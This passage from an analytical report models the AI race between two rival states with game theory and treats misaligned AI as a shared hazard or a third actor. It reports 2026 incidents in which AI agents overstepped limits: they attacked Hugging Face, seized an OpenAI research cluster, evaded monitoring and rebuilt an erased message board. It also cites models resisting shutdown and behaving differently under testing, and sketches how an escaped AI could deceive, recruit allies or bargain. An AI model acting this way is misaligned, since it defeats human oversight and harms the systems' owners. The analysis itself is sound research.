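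No model in these incidents is reported to have stolen its own weights, which is the largest step missing from full independence of its developer. Anthropic said that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three incidents, and that the tests ran on machines with no access to the company's sensitive systems. OpenAI's agents came closer by gaining administrator control of one of its research clusters, but the company's summary of the incident describes no theft of weights.

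None of these inquiries were designed to measure self-replication, so they provide no success rate or trend over time. Different agents also completed the separate steps, often with safeguards off. If a single system had a 50% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four in about one of every sixteen attempts. Those odds are low for one agent, but they are less reassuring when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents.

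OpenAI looked back over a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model and found that, as training went on, agents more often communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to probe the systems around them. This suggests that training was strengthening these behaviours rather than merely failing to remove them, although the result covers only one training run and OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight.

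### Bad tests or a warning?

Sceptics can attribute much of this record to the test conditions. Developers and evaluators had switched off safeguards, left internet access open or set unsolvable tasks. OpenAI stressed that the conditions in outside evaluators' tests did not reflect ordinary deployment. After the Hugging Face attack, it found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

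The faults in the tests explain why agents looked for workarounds better than they explain what the agents did next. AISI found that its agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. The Hugging Face agents kept attacking for days after they had the flags. They also ran experiments together in which some agents sacrificed their own runs. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done things like this, even if it ran for a long time. A developer who tests each agent separately would not see what the agents can do together.

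Monitoring also looks like a less secure remedy than it did in July. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But such a system is of little use if the reasoning no longer shows what an agent is doing, and according to Fortune's report on disclosure laws, OpenAI found that the reasoning of Astra, its next major model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

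An assessor can record precursors from these disclosures, including how many agents joined in, how many refused, how long people took to notice and which steps towards independence the agents completed. This record would cover only one side, because the models named in the disclosures all came from American companies. The absence of Chinese models could mean good control, poor detection or nondisclosure.

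The swarm of 11 July came closest to being a third party. Its members had names and divided the work among themselves, and for a few days they attacked a company without orders from anyone. An analyst with access to the message board could have worked out their aim and which servers they controlled. But every machine they used belonged to someone else, their aim came from a badly designed test, and many of them disappeared when a batch of runs ended. By the end of July, none remained for a government to deter, bargain with or pursue.

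## Can misaligned AI be modelled as a hazard both rivals share?

An analyst can include a danger in a comparison of Blue and Red without identifying an opponent behind it. Planners can estimate how each side's choices affect the likelihood of nuclear fallout and how badly it would hurt both, even though fallout has no aims or budget. The shared-hazard model treats loss of control over AI the same way, as a probability of disaster for both sides that depends on what both of them do. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know a rogue AI's identity, its goals or whose computers it runs on.

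In the earlier worked example about racing, Red had no decision to make. In reality Red can also race or hold back, and Blue's best choice may depend on what it expects Red to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on each other, can model this with only a few quantities.

### A game with a shared disaster

Blue and Red each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to build a very powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one side races alone and keeps control of the AI, it wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains V and the other side loses L. If either side loses control of its AI, the result is a disaster in which each side loses D. The chance of disaster is p1 if one side races, p2 if both do, and zero if neither does.

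Suppose Blue is sure that Red will hold back. If Blue races, it gets V with probability 1 − p1 and the disaster with probability p1, so it expects to score (1 − p1) × V − p1 × D. If it holds back, it scores 0. Holding back is therefore the better reply when p1 × D is larger than (1 − p1) × V, which rearranges to

p1 > V / (V + D).

L does not appear, because Blue has no defeat to fear from a rival that isn't racing.

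If Red races, Blue faces a different calculation. By holding back, it suffers either defeat or disaster, and expects to score −(1 − p1) × L − p1 × D. By racing, it has an even chance of gaining V or losing L, provided nobody loses control. If V and L are equal, those two prospects cancel out and Blue expects −p2 × D. Holding back is then the better reply only when

(p2 − p1) × D > (1 − p1) × L.

The left side is the extra damage Blue should expect if it joins the race. The right side is the harm from defeat, multiplied by the chance that no disaster occurs, since a disaster would make defeat irrelevant.

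To illustrate these conditions with invented numbers, let V and L be 10 and D be 100, which makes disaster ten times as bad as defeat. The first condition becomes p1 > 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. The table gives Blue's expected score for three pairs of probabilities, and Red's scores mirror them. If both sides hold back, each scores 0 in every row.

| Chance of disaster (one races / both race) | Blue races alone | Both race | Red races alone | Type of game |
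|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | 4.5 | −8 | −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% / 15% | −1 | −15 | −19 | Trust dilemma |
| 10% / 25% | −1 | −25 | −19 | Holding back is always best |

At 5 and 8 percent, Blue does better by racing, whatever Red does. Racing scores 4.5 instead of 0 if Red holds back, and −8 instead of −14.5 if Red races. Red reasons the same way, so both race and score −8, although each would have scored 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, since each gains by breaking it.

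At 10 and 15 percent, Blue no longer gains by racing if Red holds back. But if Red races, Blue still does better by racing too. The game is now a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria: both sides hold back, or both race. In either outcome, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Blue would lose 1 point by racing if Red held back, and 4 points by holding back if Red raced, so it should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that Red will.

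When p1 is 10 percent and p2 is 25 percent, Blue should hold back even if it knows that Red is racing, because the danger added by a second racer outweighs the harm of losing the race. Red faces the same scores, so it should hold back too. With p1 at 10 percent, this holds whenever p2 is above 19 percent.

### How much danger does a second racer add?

The gap between p1 and p2 determines how a state should respond to a rival that is already racing, though it gets less attention than the overall chance of disaster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, in effect sets the gap to zero. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a larger benefit than the second. If either accelerates, both suffer the same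 harm.

Their game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds that harm, and otherwise a coordination game, also called the trust dilemma. It never becomes a game in which holding back is always best, because one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm, and its rival suffers that harm whether or not it accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

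*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the same logic. If a state faces the same chance of ruin whether or not it waits, the severity of that ruin does not affect its decision. Making the disaster worse therefore deters nobody and only enlarges what the paper calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which states race even though they expect to be worse off for it.

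So a lot depends on how AI disasters would happen. If only the first powerful system can cause one, a second racer may add little risk beyond that caused by haste. If each racer independently has a 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. With the illustrative scores, Blue is then indifferent between racing and holding back when Red races. More generally, when V and L are equal and the risks are independent, holding back is the better reply to a racer whenever p1 exceeds L/D.

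The 2026 incidents suggest that the risks are at least partly separate, because agents from two competing developers acted outside their permitted limits in different places and for different reasons. However, these incidents are poor evidence about a disaster on the scale of D, and developers that use similar training methods could fail together.

Abraham and colleagues also considered a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Both countries earn returns from ordinary AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more in the meantime than rushing, and if AGI is probably still far off. When the gain from accelerating outweighs the shared harm, restraint gets harder as AGI comes closer. A one-off game could therefore mislead about how long restraint will last.

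### Would self-interested states hold back?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. They adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. On those assumptions, they say, a race risks war and loss of control, and even a controlled superintelligence would concentrate so much power in a few hands that it could end American democracy.

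They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that it is more likely if AI can give one side a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep pace, or see the danger coming and intervene. A decisive advantage would probably require a very fast jump in capability. Engineers would then have little time to develop new methods of control, and the old methods might not work on the new system.

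Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In the game above, this result depends mostly on V being small. A state that wants only to be safe gains little by beating a rival that isn't racing, so V/(V + D) falls towards zero and almost any chance of disaster makes it hold back. A government that wants to dominate its region, or to get rich first, has a larger V and may still prefer to race alone. Net assessors would want to know which kind of government they are dealing with, which cannot be learned from the model.

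Katzke and Futerman also say that verification could be far from perfect and still support restraint, because the more dangerous the race, the less confidence a state needs in its rival. The same holds in the game above, where raising the chances of disaster from 10 and 15 percent to 15 and 20 percent lowers how sure Blue must be of Red's restraint from 80 percent to 35 percent.

However, how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends heavily on the numbers assumed, and Katzke and Futerman's illustrations differ widely. In one, mutual restraint scores 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. In another, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't.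 Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it races, and it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. This second illustration leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which Katzke and Futerman also count among the dangers of racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster must be before a state would pause. Each of two states chooses either to race or to pause and take full precautions. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. The model also includes the leader's advantage in capability, the value of winning instead of losing, and technological uncertainty.

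Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1). The formulas then imply that a state should pause in reply to a pausing rival once C exceeds about 1.6, and in reply to a racing rival once it exceeds about 8.9. Between those figures the states are in a trust dilemma. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a less reliable lead.

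If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses while the other races. The leader is secure enough to be cautious, but the laggard sees taking risks as its only chance. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It challenges the expectation that a comfortable American lead would slow the whole race down.

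The model treats a pause oddly, though. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk at all. The model therefore compares reckless development with perfectly safe development. Under a real moratorium, neither side would get the prize, at least for a while. Its appeal would depend on how each government valued the existing situation, and the formulas don't include that value.

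Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising since 2023, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Most of their evidence is open letters, American polls, and safety institutes founded by Western governments and their allies. This evidence would be a poor basis for inferring how large C is for leaders in Beijing. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe.

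### When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

An office of net assessment tells leaders how far ahead or behind they are. In some race models, that knowledge makes disaster more likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Each team in the race has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose safety s succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

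More enmity raises the risk, and having more teams also raises it in most conditions. A higher µ lowers the risk because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. The effect of information is more surprising. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, because both take full precautions. In the same case, the average risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know both capabilities.

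For example, suppose Blue's capability is 1.6 and Red's is 1.3. If each side knows only its own capability, Blue can tell that it is probably ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8, wins, and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public and Blue stays at 0.8, Red can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. Red would do so because it considers Blue's victory as bad as a disaster. To prevent this, Blue reduces its safety to 0.3, where Red could not overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. Blue still wins, but the risk of disaster rises to 70 percent.

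If Red's capability had been only 0.4, public knowledge would have made the race safer, because Blue would have seen that Red could not catch up and taken full precautions. In this model, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous when it shows that the two sides are close.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model the chance that side i beats side j is

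e^(m × ki) / (e^(m × ki) + e^(m × kj)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, k is a side's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the side with the higher k becomes certain to win.

This changes the result about information. In the plotted case with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, where a side that is 0.1 ahead in k has about a 65 percent chance of winning. When m is lower, a small lead is worth too little to justify cutting corners, and the benefit of discovering wide gaps outweighs the harm of discovering narrow ones. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but a government is unlikely to know nothing about its own programme.

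Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 Washington had learned that the true count was 40 American missiles to 4 Soviet ones. They think the mistaken belief drove the United States into a risky build-up, and that it might have held back if Soviet leaders had proved the lead they claimed, because a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to race. But the case fits their model only partly, because the United States went on to build more than a thousand missiles by 1965, even though it knew by 1961 that it was ahead.

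A net assessment office could make an AI race more dangerous if the two sides are close, small leads decide the outcome and both sides learn this. But neither model covers a secret report that only Blue reads. Without such a report, Blue would probably act on a guess rather than on no estimate at all, and the missile estimate shows how expensive a guess made out of fear can be.

Both models are about knowledge of capabilities, but in a trust dilemma, reliable evidence that Red is holding back also makes it safer for Blue to do the same. An analyst who reports that Red is six months behind should therefore also report, if possible, whether Red is trying to catch up, since reporting only the gap would mislead leaders.

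### Rivals who disagree about the danger

The game so far assumes that Blue and Red agree on p1 and p2. Abraham and colleagues assume this too. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of disaster as objective, though they suggest giving each state its own beliefs in future work.

Suppose instead that Blue holds the trust dilemma's estimates of 10 and 15 percent, while Red's estimates are 5 and 8 percent. Red races whatever Blue does. If Blue knows Red's estimates, it expects Red to race and races too, even though it values the result at −15, so the more optimistic side in effect decides for both. Blue would refrain from racing only if it put p2 above 19 percent.

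This can happen even if Red is not optimistic, because Blue will race if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that Red is racing, and Blue may be wrong about Red. Rendall and colleagues observe that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. If they are right, US preparations for such a race could start one.

An analyst can fix the arithmetic by giving each side its own estimates and its own losses from a disaster. If Red depended less on networked systems and stood to lose only 50, its threshold for holding back against a restrained Blue would be 10/60, or about 17 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for Blue. At a p1 of 10 percent, Red would race alone but Blue wouldn't. Net assessors are used to looking for such asymmetries, and the game gives them a reason to look for them in attitudes to AI risk as well as in chips and data centres.

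The game also treats each country as a single calculating player, which is a harder problem. RAND's analysts made that mistake when they predicted where a sensible Soviet government would base its bombers. Companies build most advanced AI, and officials, generals and executives may each be pursuing different goals. An analyst should therefore treat the game's best reply as a hypothesis and check it against what the organisations on each side have done.

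### A probability that nobody can measure

Estimates of the danger vary so widely that they can support any row of the table. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The incidents of 2026 show how often agents broke out of particular tests, but nobody knows how to convert those rates into a chance of disaster for two great powers.

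The choice of estimate also has large effects in a more elaborate model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a baseline 75 percent chance of catastrophe when developers go at full speed. A shared rule on pace would reduce this to 5.8 percent, an improvement of about 69 percentage points. If the full-speed figure is 25 percent, the improvement is only 21 points. The paper also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent, a range that includes the 9.1 percent threshold in the illustrative game.

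A defender of the model can reply that decision-makers only need to know whether p1 is above V/(V + D), which is sometimes easier than estimating p1 itself. If disaster is a hundred times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is about 1 percent, so people who disagree about whether the risk is 5 or 50 percent can still agree to hold back against a restrained rival. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates.

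This reply has merit, but it moves much of the argument from p1 to D, which is no easier to measure. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as annihilation sets D equal to L. With V also at 10, that leader would race against a restrained rival if the chance of disaster were below 50 percent. Someone who counts all future generations might set D so high that no risk is acceptable. An analyst who picks a single D has therefore made a political choice, and it would be more honest to report the range of D over which each conclusion holds.

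Analysts can at least track beliefs about the danger over time, and those beliefs determine what the players in this game do. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. If officials resemble them, a government's estimate of the risk could change quickly as its staff learn more.

### A danger that can respond

Unlike fallout, a misaligned AI might look for gaps in the precautions against it. Some advanced systems already behave differently when they can tell that developers are testing them, so an estimate of p1 from such tests could be too low for the systems that matter most. A rogue AI might also offer to help one side, which would change the value of winning and the harm from a disaster after both sides had made their choices.

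Modellers can partly meet this objection by letting the probability vary. In *Racing to the Precipice*, it depends on the safety level the winner chooses. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, lets risks accumulate as development continues. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. It finds that a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In all three, though, the probability changes only with people's choices or with time.

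Modelling misaligned AI as a shared hazard may be good enough for the decision to race. Blue's leaders have to choose before any AI has escaped, and an analyst can account for a system's capacity for deception by raising the estimate of p1, much as an insurer charges more to cover a house in an area with many burglars without predicting how one would break in.

After an AI escaped, governments would have to decide whether to shut down data centres, whether to tell the rival, and how the AI might react to either. The shared-hazard model can't help with these decisions because it ends as soon as one side loses control. It also uses a single number, D, for every outcome from a week of power cuts to the end of both countries. The agents at OpenAI, for example, set up a new message board after engineers had erased the old one. To represent an exchange like that, an analyst has to give the AI moves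 of its own.

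## Can a misaligned AI be modelled as a third actor?

The third-actor model treats a rogue AI as a player alongside Blue and Red, with its own aims, resources and choices. RAND and the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, have suggested thinking about AI in roughly this way, though they say more about why such an actor might appear than about how to assess it.

### Two proposals

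In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of problems he had drawn up with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. AGI might give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back in kind. It might shift power towards the states that adopt it best, for example by making forces easier to find or hide. It might help amateurs build dangerous weapons. The race to build it might cause a war, because governments act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve.

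Those four problems concern what people and states do with AGI, or do to get it first. The remaining one, which Mitre calls "artificial entities", concerns AGI itself, which might have enough autonomy and agency "to be considered an independent actor on the global stage". His example is a system with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its confinement, operates across computer networks and, in the extreme case, resists being switched off. Mitre urged the government to plan for a loss of control, and RAND now runs exercises that simulate White House meetings on responding to advanced AI. Mitre didn't discuss what the entity might want or own.

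The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) comes closer to a method. It starts from a formula that American security agencies often use, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat is intent times capability. Intent normally belongs to people, but analysts who accept Bostrom's argument about intermediate aims think the AI itself could supply it.

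An analyst can record a misaligned AI as a weakness of the side that owns it, Blue or Red, while that side can still stop it. The AI needs a separate entry as a third actor only after its owner loses control of it.

Read literally, the formula implies that a system without intent poses no threat, however capable it is. The Federation of American Scientists warns against this reading because the terms affect each other. With powerful AI, a vulnerability can even be the source of the threat, as when Blue supervises its AI badly and the AI escapes as a result. Red's army, by contrast, exists however careful Blue is. A net assessor would therefore have to study the third actor partly by studying Red's and Blue's laboratories.

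### What analysts would have to find out

An assessment of a rogue AI would need at least seven entries.

| Entry | What analysts would estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips it can use, and for how long | The chips belong to other people |
| Money | Income, and the cost of renting machines | Payments may pass through stolen accounts |
| Access | Networks and equipment it can operate | Owners may not know they have lost control |
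| Human helpers | Who works for it, and why | Some may think they work for a person |
| Copies | How many are running, and how well they coordinate | Copies can lie idle or change |
| Aims | Outcomes it steers towards | Behaviour under testing may mislead |
| Agreements | Whether it can make promises and keep them | It has no record of doing so |

An AI's computing power, money and number of copies depend on each other, so they are easier to estimate together. If each copy needs eight chips, an AI with 10,000 chips can run 1,250 copies at once. To get more chips, it has to steal them, find a patron or pay rent. Suppose the machines for one copy rent for $20 an hour. A copy that earns $30 an hour can pay for its own expansion, while one that earns $15 will run out of money. These numbers are invented, but even before any AI escaped, analysts could measure the real ones every year by comparing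 what AI agents earn unaided with the cost of their machines.

Analysts might also be able to put an upper limit on a rogue AI's computing power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage points out that a chip can do only so many calculations a second and that the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated. Inspectors could therefore record what owners use most of those chips for. Brundage calls the remainder "dark compute". He wants the records so that inspectors can check whether states and companies follow agreed rules, but analysts could also use them to set the limit. If inspectors had accounted for 98 percent of advanced chips, an AI hiding among the rest could have at most 2 percent. The limit would not hold if the AI was running in a data centre whose owner thought the machines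 were doing something else. That is hard to rule out since agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters in 2026.

The last two entries, aims and agreements, matter most for predicting what the AI and the two states would do to each other. Political scientists and economists typically model such questions by treating war as a failure to strike a deal.

### Two players can always find a deal

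*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009), a survey of the theory, starts from the fact that war is wasteful. If both sides agree on how a war would probably turn out, they can divide what is in dispute to match that outcome and avoid the losses of war. James Fearon set out this argument in 1995, and much of the later literature is about why wars happen anyway.

Let the disputed resources be worth 1. War destroys a share d of them, and the winner takes what is left. If Blue wins with probability p, it expects p × (1 − d) from war, and Red expects (1 − p) × (1 − d). Together they expect 1 − d, which is less than the whole. So both sides prefer peace to war whenever Blue's share lies between

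p × (1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d).

The gap between those two limits is d, so a deal is possible whenever war destroys anything. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the resources, Blue will accept any share above 0.4, and Red will let Blue have any share below 0.6.

The guarantee holds only if both sides agree on p, keep their promises and can divide the prize. Even then, a third player can remove the guarantee.

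### Three players may not

With a rogue AI as a third player, any two of the three can join forces against the other. Everyone still knows the odds and keeps every promise. If two allies have a 90 percent chance of winning, and war again destroys a fifth of the resources, the allies together expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the original resources, and the player they attack expects 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

A peace deal is safe only if every pair of players holds at least 0.72, since a pair holding less would gain by attacking. The three pairs' holdings must therefore add up to at least 3 × 0.72 = 2.16. But each player belongs to two pairs, so this sum counts each player's share twice and always equals 2, which means no division can satisfy all three pairs.

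Suppose a deal gives Blue and Red 0.36 each and the AI 0.28. Blue and Red together hold 0.72, so they have no reason to attack the AI, but Red and the AI hold only 0.64. The AI can therefore propose a joint attack on Blue, with 0.40 of the expected gains for Red and 0.32 for itself, which is better for both than the deal. Blue can outbid the AI by raising Red's peaceful share to 0.42 and cutting its own to 0.30. But Blue and the AI would then hold only 0.58, and they would gain by attacking Red. Some pair can improve on any deal the three make.

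If w is the allies' chance of winning and d is the share of resources war would destroy, a safe deal exists only when w × (1 − d) is no more than two thirds. When w is 0.9, this means war would have to destroy at least 26 percent of the resources.

Jackson and Morelli include this among their five causes of bargaining failure. In *Multiple Threats to Peace*, Ray (2010) proves a related result for a society where several groups might each fight everyone else, information is complete and all payments are binding. The society can always buy off one such group, but may be unable to buy off all of them at once. For example, in a version of the model where cost rises with the square of effort and fighting destroys nothing else, a group with a fifth of the population wins one conflict in three. After subtracting the cost of its effort, the group values fighting at 22 percent of the prize, so keeping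 the peace with five such groups would take 111 percent of the prize.

The kind of prize also matters. In Ray's model, small groups are dangerous because they can divide the prize among few members. They lose this advantage if the winners would use the prize for something they all share, such as official status for their religion. A peaceful settlement is then possible if the groups can compensate each other. Chips and electricity are divisible, so an AI competing for them would be competing for the kind of prize that makes peace less stable.

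Nuclear weapons make the three-player result less alarming. A nuclear war between Blue and Red would destroy far more than 26 percent of what they were fighting over, so an equal division would be safe under the formula. The danger is greater in far less destructive conflicts, such as sabotage or the seizure of data centres, where an AI with hacking skills would also be most useful as an ally.

### How well does a rogue AI fit the model?

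*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the two-player model to AI systems and people. Goldstein limits the argument to AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about an opponent's choices and are roughly as powerful as people. He concludes that the usual reasons for expecting a deal rather than war are weaker for such systems than for states.

One problem is that humans and the AI may disagree about who would win. People have fought each other often enough to learn something about their chances, but they have never fought an AI. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. Goldstein also expects some people to refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, which amounts to setting their own chance of winning at 100%.

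An AI might exploit this uncertainty. Jackson and Morelli give an example of a country that is equally likely to be strong, with a 75 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 25 percent chance. Suppose an AI takes that country's place, people can't tell whether it is strong or weak, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting. An offer that is certain to prevent war must give the AI at least 70 percent, because a strong AI could expect that much from fighting. A weak AI can pretend to be strong and collect the same amount. People are left with 30 percent at most, while fighting would bring them 45 percent on average, so they do better by risking war.

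A bargain may also fail because an AI that is improving quickly may not keep a promise to accept the same terms later. Suppose the resources are worth 1 now and 1 in a later round. War permanently destroys a fifth of them, and the winner of a war now keeps the rest in both rounds. People have a 90 percent chance of winning now, but the AI will have a 90 percent chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to people. If they wait, the AI can demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the later round. Even if the AI gives them everything now, they can expect no more than 1 + 0.28 = 1.28, so they attack, or the AI expects them to and attacks first. If the AI's later chance were only 50 percent, waiting could be worth up to 1.6 to people, and a deal would be possible.

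Some of the most obvious deals would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken people. Goldstein therefore recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities. This would help if the people agreeing to the cap could enforce it on a system that had already escaped.

If a war started, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein uses a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. A side then does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States base such expectations on lines that both can recognise, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its machines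 may be located among ours.

The AI does have something to lose, though. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested publishing a "price list" for attacks. Goldstein revives this idea and imagines matching each human city to a computing cluster. This works better with two players than with three. If a cluster belongs to a company in Red's territory, Blue cannot destroy the cluster to punish the AI without also attacking Red.

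The model also applies only if there is some compromise the AI would accept. Jackson and Morelli treat leaders who believe they are carrying out the will of a higher being separately, because such leaders may reject every compromise. An AI that had a single aim and would not give up any of it for safety would be similar. An analyst who found such an AI could leave out the bargaining and estimate only its capabilities.

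### Would an AI take sides?

Goldstein treats humanity as one player, so his version can't show whether an AI would side with Blue or Red. A net assessor would probably worry most about the kind of alliance Lukas Gloor imagined, between an escaped AI and a foreign government. The AI needs computers and protection from shutdown, which a government losing a race might provide in exchange for capability it can't build fast enough itself.

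In the three-player example, Red joined the AI because it trusted the AI to hand over 0.40. Suppose instead that the AI could turn on Red after they beat Blue. The AI would have an 80 percent chance of winning, and the war would destroy another fifth of what was left. Red could then expect only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of the spoils. Since the allies expect spoils of 0.72, Red's share would be worth about 0.12. This is well below the 0.36 it gets from peace, so a well-informed Red would refuse to join the AI.

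So an AI that nobody trusts should have trouble finding allies, and this is one way its failure to fit the model makes conflict less likely. But Red's refusal depends on what it expects Blue to do. If Red thinks Blue is about to accept the same offer, it expects to be attacked by both Blue and the AI and left with 0.08, so 0.12 looks better. Blue can reason the same way about Red. The AI might recruit one of them without being trustworthy, by persuading each that the other was close to agreeing.

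This is again a trust dilemma, which suggests that analysts should watch for governments that are far behind, or that believe a rival has already made a private arrangement with an AI, because they have the strongest reason to make one too. The evidence would probably be ambiguous. If Red suddenly became better at hacking, it might have hired good people, stolen an American model or accepted help from an AI system that it didn't control, and its new strength would endanger Red itself only in the last case.

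Goldstein proposes giving AI systems a strong national identity, with some political and legal rights, so that they identify with existing states and don't form a government of their own. This might help humanity by making a common AI front less likely. For Blue and Red, it would mean building AI systems loyal to one side in their rivalry. A net assessor would probably find such systems easier to classify, but they wouldn't necessarily make war less likely.

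### One actor or many?

Thousands of copies of a program may not form a single actor. They could receive different instructions, learn different things after they separate, or compete for the same machines. For example, some agents refused to join the Hugging Face attack.

Goldstein answers that the structure of the conflict matters more than the structure of the AI side. A single very capable system, a swarm of identical agents or an organisation of different ones could each fight a war. He suggests that such an organisation might develop from AI workers who begin with strikes against the companies that employ them. They could then share the cost of research that benefits all of them, and eventually set up forces for mutual protection and raise taxes to pay for them. Even without a government, they could wage something like guerrilla war.

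The sketch is speculative, but the general point holds for states too. Jackson and Morelli argue that the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians looks two-sided but involves many parties, because each side contains factions that can wreck an agreement. Net assessors could describe a population of AI copies much as they describe a rival's armed services and ministries, by asking which ones act together, on which questions and for how long.

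If actors are counted by coordination, a rogue AI that splits into factions becomes several actors. Each faction is weaker than the united AI, so people may find it easier to defeat. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with varied designs partly to make it harder for them to act together. But this diversity may hurt if people mean to negotiate, because every extra faction is another party that can break a deal or join one of the others.

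### Reading motives into software

Describing an AI as having aims and alliances may lead analysts to mistake a faulty program for a strategist. The Federation of American Scientists reports experiments in which models interfered with tests or resisted shutdown. It also notes critics' objections that many of these experiments took place in artificial settings, and that some gave the model an explicit goal that practically invited such behaviour. Showing that a model can scheme does not show that it is likely to do so unprompted in ordinary use. Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues, whom the Federation cites, compare the search for scheming AI with earlier attempts to find language in apes.

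The bargaining model requires less of an actor than the critics fear. Jackson and Morelli call an action rational if it brings the best expected result available, given what the actor believes. An actor can meet this definition without feelings or even accurate beliefs, but it needs some consistency. A system whose apparent aim changes whenever someone rewords its instructions has no stable preferences for a table of gains and losses to describe.

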